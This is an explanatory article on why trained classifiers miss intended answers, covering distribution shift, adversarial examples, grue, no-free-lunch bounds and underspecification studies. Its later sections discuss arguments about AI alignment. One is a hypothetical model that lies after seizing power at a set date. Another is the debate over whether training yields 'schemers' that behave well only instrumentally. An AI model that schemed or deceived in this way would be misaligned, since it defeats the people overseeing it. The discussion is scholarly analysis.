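# Distribution shift and adversarial examples: why learned systems miss the intended answer

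## Training, testing and the intended answer

Distribution shift and adversarial examples can both cause a machine-learning model that scores well on its tests to give wrong answers. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the probability distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on, caused, for example, by a change of camera or season. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err, usually in a way that would not mislead a person. One explanation for both kinds of error is that many different rules fit the same training data, and the data alone do not favour the rule the model's makers intended.

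### Training as a search

Much of the evidence concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and in particular neural networks that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning). Each example pairs an input x, such as a photograph, with a label y, such as "cow". The network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. For any photograph, the formula returns one number per category, and a final step called softmax rescales these numbers to be positive and add up to one. People read them as probabilities, such as 0.9 for cow and 0.1 for camel. The model's answer is the category with the highest number.

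Training is a search for parameter values that bring those probabilities into line with the labels. A *loss function* puts a price on each disagreement. The usual one for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A photograph of a cow costs about 0.1 if the model gave "cow" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave "cow" 0.01, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. Averaged over all n training examples, the loss is

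L(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

where θ stands for the parameters. The training procedure nudges θ, over and over, in a direction that lowers L. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. As Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains, it serves as a stand-in for the true risk, which is the expected loss over the whole population that the examples came from. Nobody can compute the true risk, because nobody has the whole population. The formula also has no term for what the makers meant by the labels. It contains inputs, labels and parameters, and nothing else steers the search except the design of the network and of the procedure.

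### The held-out test

A low training loss is weak evidence that a model will work on new examples. A program that memorised every training photograph and its label would reach perfect accuracy on those photographs, but could only guess on a new one. Developers therefore set some examples aside, train on the rest, and then measure accuracy on the ones they set aside. This is the *held-out test*. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split between training and test data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), public tests of this kind have become the dominant way of evaluating models, and researchers justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the previous best score on one of them.

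The statistics behind the trick are sound and simple. A fixed classifier gets each test example either right or wrong, and the share it gets wrong among n examples estimates its error rate in the population with a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/n). Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* shows that about 10,000 test examples are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. A stricter calculation, which doesn't assume a very large sample, gives about 15,000. These numbers don't depend on how the classifier works inside or whether anyone understands it.

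It matters where the test examples come from and whether the makers let the test influence their choice of model. Researchers risk such influence whenever they run one model after another on the same public test set. Makers also assume that training and test examples are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d., meaning that each is drawn separately from the same probability distribution, the *training distribution*. They usually ensure this by shuffling all their data and splitting it at random. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a well-known example. The NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions. The creators of MNIST, a popular benchmark derived from it, shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets would hold similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the two sets more alike,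 but it also discards information about which patterns hold from one writer to the next. That information would have helped to predict how well a model will do with writers who are not in its training data.

A score of 98% on a held-out test measures performance on the training distribution. It carries over to other data only as far as those data resemble the training data.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

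Suppose someone trains a classifier to tell cows from camels, using a collection of pictures in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The classifier could fit these pictures by using the animal or by using only the background. Both are *consistent functions*, meaning rules from inputs to outputs that give the right label on every training example. Both also label every held-out test picture correctly, because the test pictures come from the same collection.

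| Picture | In the training data? | Rule "animal" | Rule "background" | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | yes | cow | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | yes | camel | camel | camel |
| Cow on sand | no | cow | camel | cow |
| Camel on grass | no | camel | cow | camel |

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use this all-or-nothing version of the example and point out that one labelled picture of a cow in the desert would show whether the label refers to the animal or the background. More pictures like the original ones would leave this unclear, whether they were used for training or testing.

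The example is a thought experiment. Arjovsky and colleagues present it as one, in a milder version in which *most* cows stand in green pastures. Later papers have sometimes retold it as a laboratory result. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for example, credits Sara Beery and her co-authors with training a network to separate camels from cows. For cows, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), by Beery, Van Horn and Perona, offers only an illustration, based on three photographs that they put through a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five tags included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. For a third cow, also by the sea, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

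Their main experiment is much stronger evidence. It used camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement, at 20 places in the American Southwest. Beery and colleagues trained a network on 13,553 images from ten of the cameras. The first test used images from the same ten cameras on alternate days, which is close to an ordinary held-out test. They alternated the days because splitting the data at a single date would have introduced seasonal changes in vegetation and species. The second test used images from nine cameras not used in training. With empty frames removed, the network named the wrong animal in 19.06% of images from the familiar cameras and 41.04% of images from the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both groups, so a difference in species probably does not explain the gap.

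The background seems to explain only part of the drop in accuracy at new locations. When the researchers cropped each picture to a box around the animal, which removes most of the scenery, the error rates fell substantially, to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. The rate at new locations was still more than twice as high. A crop keeps a margin of background, and camera type, lighting and viewing angle also differ between locations. The experiment therefore establishes that accuracy drops at new locations, but not that the network had simply learned "background", as in the cow-and-camel story.

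### Label, learned rule, intended answer

The table above distinguishes some things that people often confuse when they talk about "the right answer". The *label* is whatever the dataset records for an example. The *learned rule* is the function that the trained network computes for every possible input, including inputs nobody has tried. The *intended answer* is the output that the makers want for a given input, whether or not the training data determine it.

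A label differs from the intended answer when an annotator clicks on the wrong word. When training is imperfect, the learned rule differs from the labels, and the difference shows up in the loss. A third case is more troublesome because it can't be detected from the dataset: every label is correct and the learned rule reproduces all of them, but the rule departs from the intended answer on inputs that the dataset does not contain.

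Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that some of the book's authors once advised. The company was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had samples from patients but struggled to get them from healthy men of the same age, so it asked students on a university campus to donate blood. The labels were correct, but the advisers warned that a classifier would separate the two groups almost perfectly and still be useless, because the groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet, alcohol consumption and many other ways. A held-out test on the same blood samples would have shown near-perfect accuracy.

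A toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows the same thing under controlled conditions. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the objects' positions instead of their shapes. At least three rules solve the original task (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and according to the paper, no i.i.d. test can distinguish between them.

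Geirhos and colleagues add that which of these rules is intended is "in the eye of the beholder". The loss function in a standard classifier works with category 1 and category 2, so the word "cow", from which a person might infer the intended rule, never enters the calculation. A geographer who wanted to sort photographs into grassland and desert could use the same pictures with the same two numbers. The computation would be identical, but for her the background rule would be the correct one.

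### Changes that nobody aimed, and changes that somebody did

Distribution shift and adversarial examples both take a model outside the conditions of its held-out test. A shift happens for reasons unrelated to the model's weaknesses, such as biologists putting up a new camera or a hospital buying a different scanner. It can change the inputs, the frequency of the labels, or the relation between inputs and labels. In an adversarial example, someone has chosen the change because it causes an error. Researchers usually measure average accuracy on the new data for a shift, whereas for adversarial examples they test the worst that an attacker can do to each input within some limit.

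Some cases fall between ordinary distribution shift and adversarial examples. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, all the applicants start wearing Oxfords. The distribution has shifted because people responded to the model, though no applicant has studied its parameters. Spam filtering is a more hostile version of the problem, since senders rewrite their messages to get past the filter.

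Distribution shift is the older of the two topics and came out of statistics. In 2000, Hidetoshi Shimodaira published a method for reweighting data under what he called covariate shift, where the inputs change but their relation to the labels stays the same. "Dataset shift" later became the general name in machine learning. Deliberate evasion has a separate history. By 2004, researchers had noted that spammers could defeat simple filters by adding innocent words to their emails.

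The new finding in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), was how small a change could make a network err. They took pictures that AlexNet, a leading object-recognition network of the time, classified correctly, and used an optimisation procedure to find tiny alterations that made it misclassify them. In the examples they printed, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals by eye. They named such pictures "adversarial examples". The term now also covers larger and more visible alterations, but many theoretical papers keep the original sense. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, defines an adversarial example by a small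 distance between the altered input and a natural one.

A good test score did not protect a network against adversarial examples. One of the networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on handwritten digits made only 1.64% errors on the held-out test, yet an average distortion of 0.058 was enough to cut its accuracy on the training digits from 100% to zero. Random noise did much less damage, and about half of the answers were still correct when the noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concluded that even classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. Other researchers have since interpreted the result differently. Szegedy and colleagues described the altered pictures as sitting in low-probability pockets, which random sampling around an ordinary picture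 is unlikely to find. A held-out test is also a random sample, so it can include many thousands of pictures without containing a single adversarial example, even though the researchers found one close to every picture they tried.

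## Why the data do not single out the intended answer

In the collection with every cow on grass and every camel on sand, two rules fitted all the pictures. One photograph of a cow on a beach would rule out one of them. But counting all the rules that fit, including those nobody would think of, shows that the problem is much more general than careless collection.

### Counting the rules that remain

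Suppose each picture has only three yes/no features: whether the animal has a hump, whether it stands on sand (if not, it stands on grass), and whether it is night. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible inputs. A rule assigns "camel" or "cow" to each input, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. The intended answer is "camel" for every animal with a hump and "cow" for every animal without one.

The training data contain camels on sand and cows on grass, by day and by night, which covers four of the eight inputs. Someone then adds a fifth input, a cow on sand by day, which is the kind of picture Lee and colleagues suggested. Each label eliminates half of the remaining rules, so five labels reduce 256 rules to 8. The table lists all eight, with their answers for the three unlabeled inputs.

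| Rule for "camel" | Cow on sand, night | Camel on grass, day | Camel on grass, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hump (intended) | cow | camel | camel |
| Hump and sand | cow | cow | cow |
| Hump, and either sand or night | cow | cow | camel |
| Hump, and either sand or day | cow | camel | cow |
| Sand, and either hump or night | camel | cow | cow |
| At least two of hump, sand and night | camel | cow | camel |
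| Hump by day, sand by night | camel | camel | cow |
| Hump, or sand at night | camel | camel | camel |

The extra picture eliminates the rule "sand", as Lee and colleagues intended. But eight consistent functions remain, and in each column four of them return "camel" and four return "cow". A sixth label would reduce the eight functions to four, which would still be evenly split in each of the other two columns.

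With n yes/no features there are 2^n possible inputs. If m distinct inputs have labels, the number of consistent functions is

2^(2^n − m)

and half of them return "yes" on any given input without a label. The m inputs have to be distinct because a second picture with the same three features eliminates nothing. The number grows absurdly fast. With 20 features and 10,000 labelled inputs it is 2^1,038,576, which has more than 312,000 digits. Another 10,000 labels would lower the exponent by about 1%. Only a label for every possible input brings the count down to one, and at that point there is nothing left to predict.

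### Grue

Most people would dismiss "hump by day, sand by night" as contrived. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman analyzed that reaction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called an object "grue" if someone examines it before time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Suppose t lies in the future. Every emerald examined so far is then both green and grue. The same observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the two conflict over any emerald that nobody examines before t.

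Goodman argued that we can't rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a time and the meaning of "green" doesn't. He introduced a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so "green" would seem contrived to them.

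The same method works on the camels. Let feature P be "hump by day, sand by night" and feature Q be "sand by day, hump by night". A programmer could replace the original three features with P, Q and the time of day without losing information. The contrived rule then becomes "P", and the intended rule becomes "P by day, Q by night". Which rule looks simpler depends on the features someone chose before any labels came in.

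Goodman called his own solution entrenchment. People have used "green" in many successful predictions and "grue" in none, so they are entitled to keep using "green". This reason to prefer one rule comes from the history of a language, not from the emeralds.

Modern image classifiers form their own intermediate features from pixels during training, rather than using features people chose in advance. Stuart Armstrong, who researches how to extend concepts to new situations, gives an example in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Each training image shows two handwritten digits, one above the other, that are either both zeros or both ones, and the image is labeled "zero" or "one" accordingly. People see two features that could explain the label, the top digit and the bottom digit, but Armstrong points out that there are hundreds. For example,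 the upper left curve of one zero is enough to predict the label.

He adds that further images, even unlabeled ones, can show which of these features matter. If many of the new images pair a zero with a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If the left half of a digit sometimes doesn't match the right half, a different set of candidates becomes relevant. Such images narrow down the question, but it is still up to the people who wrote the labels to say whether "zero" was supposed to refer to the top digit.

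### No free lunch

Goodman's puzzle has a mathematical counterpart. David Wolpert's 1996 paper *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* contains what people now call a no-free-lunch theorem. If every possible target function (the true rule to be learned) gets equal weight, all learning algorithms do equally well on average at predicting outputs for inputs that were not in their training data.

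The camel table is small enough to check this by hand. Suppose each of the eight rules is equally likely to be the true one. A learner that predicts cow, camel and camel for the three unlabelled pictures gets each picture right under four of the eight rules, so its average accuracy is 50%. A learner that makes the opposite predictions also averages 50%, as does one that guesses by flipping a coin.

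The theorem depends on giving all functions equal weight. Nearly all functions of 20 yes/no features look like the record of a million coin flips, with no pattern that links one input to the next. If all functions were equally likely, ten thousand labelled camels would give no information about the next one. In the actual world, animals that closely resemble labelled camels usually turn out to be camels. Learning is therefore possible, but a learner can do better than chance on new inputs only if it prefers some consistent functions to others and the preference suits the problem. This preference is called an *inductive bias*, and it does not come from the training examples.

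### What the data do settle

Suppose a learner chooses from a finite list H of candidate rules, drawn up before anyone looks at the data. Suppose also that it is a *consistent learner*, one that always returns a rule with no errors on the training examples. Consider a bad rule on the list, with a true error rate above some small number ε. The probability that it gets m independent examples all right is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is smaller than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them survives is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives the standard bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule that the learner returns has

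error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m

In this formula, m counts independent draws, including repeats. For a list of 2^20 rules (about a million), with δ = 0.01 and m = 10,000, the bound is (13.86 + 4.61)/10,000, or about 0.2%. So 10,000 examples are enough to reject, with 99% confidence, every rule on the list with an error rate above about 0.2%.

This is possible only because the list of rules, H, is limited. If H contained every function of 20 yes/no features, ln|H| would be about 727,000 and the same formula would put the error below 7,300%, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Someone has to shorten the list first, and the choice of which rules to leave off is an inductive bias.

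The guarantee also covers only the distribution from which the examples came. In the original cow-and-camel collection, the "animal" and "background" rules both have an error rate of zero, so the bound holds for both. Using ten million pictures of the same kind instead of ten thousand would tighten the bound to about 0.0002%, but both rules would still satisfy it.

### When a rare disagreement matters

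A training distribution can include every possible input and still leave two rules practically impossible to tell apart. Suppose two candidate rules give different answers on a randomly drawn input with probability p. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that, for any learner given fewer than 1/(2p) examples, at least one of the two rules has at least a one-in-four chance of being missed when it is the true one. This is because a learner that has seen no example on which the rules differ has no grounds for choosing between them.

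Their example is a program that compares two whole numbers written in binary. One rule checks whether the left number is greater than or equal to the right, and the other checks whether it is strictly greater. The training pairs are drawn uniformly, so every pair is possible and the two labels are about equally common. The rules differ only when the numbers are equal. For 20-digit binary numbers, that happens about once in a million pairs, and the theorem requires more than half a million examples. For 50-digit binary numbers, it requires more than 500 trillion. A model that learned "greater than" by mistake would still be right on 99.9999% of random 20-digit pairs and would pass almost any held-out test.

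A user could still encounter the mistake often. Suppose a shop used the model to check whether a payment covers a bill, so the intended rule is "greater than or equal to". Most customers pay the exact amount, and the model would reject nearly all of them.

György and colleagues therefore want developers of reasoning systems to aim instead for *exact learning* (a term from Dana Angluin's work in 1988), which means getting the right answer on every possible input. Exact learning minimises the largest expected loss on any single input, while ordinary training minimises the average over inputs. They note that a model that does well by this measure does well under every possible distribution of inputs, so exact learning amounts to doing well under the worst possible distribution shift.

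They limit the proposal to tasks such as arithmetic and deduction, where the rules are clear and a well-formed question has a definite set of correct answers. For image and speech recognition, where only the data define the task, they say that good performance on data of any origin is "clearly impossible to achieve in general". This limit applies to telling cows from camels, which is an image recognition task.

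The paper also shows that what is learned depends on both the examples and the learner. A maximum-margin classifier separates two classes with the flat boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. György and colleagues prove that for any rule of this flat-boundary type on inputs of d binary digits, there is a set of at most 2d + 2 examples from which the maximum-margin classifier will learn exactly that rule. Two 20-digit binary numbers give d = 40, so 82 well-chosen examples are enough, whereas half a million random ones cannot guarantee that the rule is learned. But whoever chooses the examples has to know both the rule and the learner. György and colleagues expect a multi-layer neural network trained on the same set to perform very poorly.

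György and colleagues tried a less demanding kind of help in an experiment on logic puzzles. Each puzzle gave some facts and if-then rules and asked whether a conclusion followed. Zhang and co-authors had earlier trained a network to near-perfect accuracy on puzzles from one generator, but that accuracy did not carry over to puzzles from another generator, even though both generators covered the same space of puzzles. György and colleagues trained a network on worked solutions as well as answers, so that it learned to carry out one deduction at a time. It correctly answered practically every puzzle from its own generator and 99.9% of those from the other. Changing what the network had to imitate led to a large improvement, though still short of exactness.

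One objection they discuss is that ordinary methods keep improving and may eventually eliminate the mistakes that matter. They accept that this is possible, but consider even unlikely errors unacceptable when one could be catastrophic. Another objection is that nobody may be able to tell when a learner has succeeded. Exhaustively checking a neural network on pairs of 20-digit binary numbers might require running it on all 2^40 pairs, about a trillion. They hope formal verification will help, and argue that the goal is worth having even where nobody can confirm that a system has reached it.

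### From "many" to "probably"

People draw conclusions of very different strength from the count. The weakest is that many functions are consistent with the data, which follows from arithmetic whenever some inputs have no label. A stronger conclusion is that the data alone do not single out the intended function. This is also true if "alone" means without any restriction on the candidates or preference among them. In the camel table, the top row and the seven below it fit the five labels equally well.

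The strongest conclusion is that training will *probably* return an unintended function. It doesn't follow from the other two, because the probability depends on how the learner chooses a rule. A learner that picks one of the eight camel rules at random will return an unintended rule seven times out of eight. If it instead picks the rule that uses the fewest features, it will always return "hump". Given P and Q in place of hump and sand, that same learner will always return "hump by day, sand by night". The labels are the same in all three cases, but the chance of an unintended rule is 7/8, zero or one, depending on the learner and the features used to describe the pictures.

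The philosopher Arvan (2025) nevertheless defends the strongest conclusion, that misalignment in large language models is always vastly more probable than alignment, however much evidence researchers collect. His article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* summarises his paper in the journal *AI & Society*, which applies Goodman's puzzle and related philosophical problems to these models. He argues that for every function in line with human values that the evidence seems to confirm, infinitely many "misaligned" functions fit the same evidence but produce different behaviour at some later time.

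His example in Scientific American compares a model that always tells people the truth with one that does so until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lies. No test before that date could tell the two apart. The date has passed without such an event, which rules out that second model but not the same model with a date still to come.

Arvan is right that no finite set of tests can exclude every such function, but his inference from this to the claim that misalignment is more probable is much weaker. Infinitely many functions can't all have the same positive probability, because the total would exceed one. Some must be less probable than others, so the number of functions of each kind doesn't determine which kind is more probable. If the plain truthful rule has a probability of 1/2 and its dated variants have probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, the variants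 together are exactly as probable as the plain rule. To show that misalignment is more probable, Arvan would have to show that training gives the variants a higher total probability than this.

The argument also applies to many other things, including the laws of physics. Every law has rivals that agree with it until some future date, and physicists do not treat those rivals as more probable. The forum post *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible* defends Arvan's side. It accepts that the simplest explanation is usually a safe choice for nature, but denies this for language models, because their learning algorithms can have complex unintended consequences when conditions change. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what learning algorithms do. The infinite number of alternatives does not support it, so it would need evidence from training.

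### The case against counting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack this kind of reasoning. They respond to an argument, discussed by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, that training an advanced AI system is likely to produce a schemer, meaning a system that behaves well in training only as a means to some other goal. The argument's premises are that a great many goals would produce this behaviour and that few goals are the intended ones.

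Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. Networks that merely fit their training examples can do almost anything on new ones, so they far outnumber the networks that also generalise. By the same logic, training should nearly always produce a network that fails its held-out test. Belrose and Pope work this out for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training set has about 430 million digits. The fraction of these functions that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute, yet the network generalised to its test problems.

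Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on other data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do this. The networks reached near-perfect training accuracy but scored less than 53% on the test, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training from the same setup also fitted the training data, and scored 98.5% on the test. The bad solutions often had parameters close to those of the good one, yet ordinary training did not end up in them. So this kind of training does not select at random from the functions that fit the data.

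Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which says to give every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. But "every possibility" can mean different things. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a forum post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a straight line drawn at random across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that fits inside the circle. The chance is 1/3 if "at random" means choosing the two end points, 1/2 if it means choosing a point along a radius, and 1/4 if it means choosing the midpoint anywhere in the disc. The camel table has the same problem. Giving each rule equal probability gives "hump" a chance of 1/8. Giving each number of features (one, two or three) equal probability gives it 1/3, because it is the only rule in the table with a single feature.

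A commenter objected that the choice of description hardly matters for AI, because goals friendly to humans make up a tiny share of the total under almost any reasonable one. The post's author replied with a biological comparison. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishingly small fraction would produce legs, yet animals have legs because evolution selects for them. The author grants that a count gives some evidence, but says it should carry less weight the further it is from how people actually train these systems. This position seems more defensible than the title of Belrose and Pope's essay, since a count can be a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about the learner.

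In the discussion below *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and others developed a more technical reply. They argue that Belrose and Pope count the wrong things and should instead count the ways of specifying a function, such as the computer programs or parameter settings that produce it. Suppose a program has 30 binary digits and a simple rule takes up only the first 10. The other 20 can be anything, so about a million programs carry out that rule. A complicated rule that needs 25 digits leaves 5 free, so only 32 programs carry it out. If training resembled a random draw of programs, it would strongly favour simple functions, and networks would generalise just as they do.

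This version escapes the parody, but it adds the assumption that training resembles a random draw from programs or parameter settings. Another participant asked what counting the possibilities still contributes once they have unequal weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet a guess close to 0.6 is very safe.

The addition network shows only that training tends to find rules that pass a held-out test, and a shortcut can pass one too. The star-and-moon network of Geirhos and colleagues passed its held-out test by using position instead of shape. Belrose and Pope write that deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want". Their examples support this for data that resemble the training data, but they give much less reason to expect it where two rules agree throughout training and give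 different answers afterwards.

### A preference without a prohibition

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains in more detail how a learner can have an enormous range of functions available and still generalise, as long as it prefers some of them to others. Wilson calls such a preference a *soft inductive bias*. A soft bias penalises certain functions but, unlike a hard bias, does not exclude them, so the learner can still choose one if the data support it strongly enough.

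Wilson's running example is a curve with terms up to x^15. If the data are 15 or fewer points on a straight line, infinitely many such curves pass through all of them, and most swing wildly in between. Wilson penalises every term, and higher powers more heavily, so the fitted curve uses higher powers only when the data require them and returns a straight line when the data lie on one. He compared this penalised curve with an ordinary 15th-order curve and a simple quadratic on three problems, with training sets of various sizes. The penalised curve did as well as the others or better in every case. The quadratic could not follow complicated data, and the ordinary 15th-order curve did poorly when data were scarce.

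A relative of the finite-class bound describes the general case. Before seeing the data, assign each function h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to no more than one. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

The formula now uses the weight of the function that the learner returns instead of the size of the list. With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, a function of weight 2^−20 gets a margin of about 3%. (This is looser than the earlier 0.2% because the formula also covers rules that make some errors in training.) A function of weight 2^−10,000 gets a margin of 59%, which is close to useless. The number of other functions that the model could have represented does not affect the margin. If short descriptions get more weight, a model that fits its data and compresses to a small file has a good guarantee. Wilson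 reports that researchers have computed informative bounds of this type for models with billions of parameters.

This largely explains why training doesn't return one of the countless functions that fit the examples and fail everywhere else. It does not show that training returns the intended function, because this bound, like the earlier one, covers only the training distribution. With the original cow-and-camel pictures, a preference for short descriptions could even favour the background, since a program that recognises a patch of green can be much shorter than one that recognises a cow from every angle. The result in such a case depends on which functions are simple for neural networks in particular, and researchers have measured this.

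## What decides between answers that fit equally well

A neural network's parameters start at random values, and training goes through the examples in random order. A number called the *random seed* sets these random choices. Researchers have trained dozens of networks with the same design, data and settings, changing only the seed. These networks often score equally well on the held-out test but give different answers to other inputs, so the design, data and settings don't fully determine the rule a network learns.

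### One growth rate, many epidemics

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues report the broadest set of these experiments in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training pipeline, the full procedure for training and checking a model, *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data. Formally, the pipeline searches a set F of functions, and F* is the subset whose expected loss on the training distribution is close to the lowest possible. A pipeline that selects on this loss alone can return any member of F*. The final version of the paper, published in 2022, links the problem to the habit of checking models mainly on data from the training distribution.

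F* is narrower than the set of consistent functions counted earlier. It excludes functions that fit the training examples but fail the held-out test, so Belrose and Pope's parody of the counting argument does not apply to it.

D'Amour and colleagues begin with an example that needs no neural network. A standard model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who are infectious and R who have recovered. The number of infectious people changes at the rate

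dI/dt = βIS/N − I/D

where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. In the first weeks nearly everyone can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal this difference, but not β or D separately. Suppose the rate is 0.1 per day. All the rows below match it, and the last column follows from the formula for the peak, 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD.

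| Days infectious (D) | β | Early growth per day | Share of population infectious at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 15% |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.1 | 53% |

D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from this same model, so a wrong choice of model could not explain their results. They fitted β and D to the early infections. The fitted curves matched each other on that data but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The fitted value of D depended on the starting value used in the search. Epidemiologists avoid this problem by using other evidence, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

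The same thing happened with real genetic data. People usually inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so one variant can stand in for another in a formula that predicts a trait. The researchers built 1,000 formulas for eye pressure from the UK Biobank, each with a different choice of stand-ins. All did about equally well on British participants. Their performance varied far more on participants whom the study classed as "non-British", and a formula's rank in the first group barely predicted its rank in the second (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order).

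### Changing only the seed

D'Amour and colleagues tested neural networks with *stress tests*, which check behaviour that the held-out test does not measure. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also took BiT, a bigger network already trained on another collection of about 300 million images (*pretraining*), and trained 30 copies of it further on ImageNet (*fine-tuning*). Some stress tests used ImageNet pictures with heavy artificial damage. Another, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies, with the standard deviation between them in percentage points.

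| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On pixelated pictures, the ResNet-50 copies differed more than twenty times as much as on ordinary ones. A copy's held-out score did not reliably predict how it would do on the damaged pictures. Copies with the same score also made different mistakes. Two ResNet-50s gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary pictures and 51% of the ObjectNet pictures.

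The averages in the table matter at least as much as the spread. All the ResNet-50s did badly on pixelated pictures, and a lucky seed recovered only a few of the 56 points lost, so the seed explains only a small part of this failure. The data didn't necessarily force the rest, because copies of one network cover only a small part of F*. D'Amour and colleagues expect that changing other choices, such as the optimiser or the learning rate, would reveal a much larger set.

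Their medical results are similar but come from smaller samples. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the held-out test (p = 0.007). The researchers also tested ten copies of a skin-condition classifier on four skin types, and only one type showed more variation than sampling noise would easily explain (p = 0.03). One result in four is weak evidence, and they call it exploratory.

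Researchers trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, all with similar held-out scores. Most patients have a routine blood panel in the morning, while doctors order extra tests for those who need closer watching. The timing and choice of tests therefore reflect the doctors' concern, in ways that may not transfer to another hospital. When the researchers shifted the clock in the test records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant, performance fell by amounts that varied between versions. Two versions that differed only in their random seed each changed many decisions, mostly about different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on the held-out test, so this information was not necessary for that score.

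### A hundred BERTs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, studied a shortcut in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, using the standard MNLI dataset. Only the initial values of a small final layer and the order of the training examples differed between runs. Accuracy on held-out MNLI examples stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. All 100 models got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 held-out examples right and the same 526 wrong.

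In the MNLI dataset, a sentence that reuses the words of another usually follows from it, so word overlap is a useful shortcut. Another dataset, HANS, contains pairs for which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

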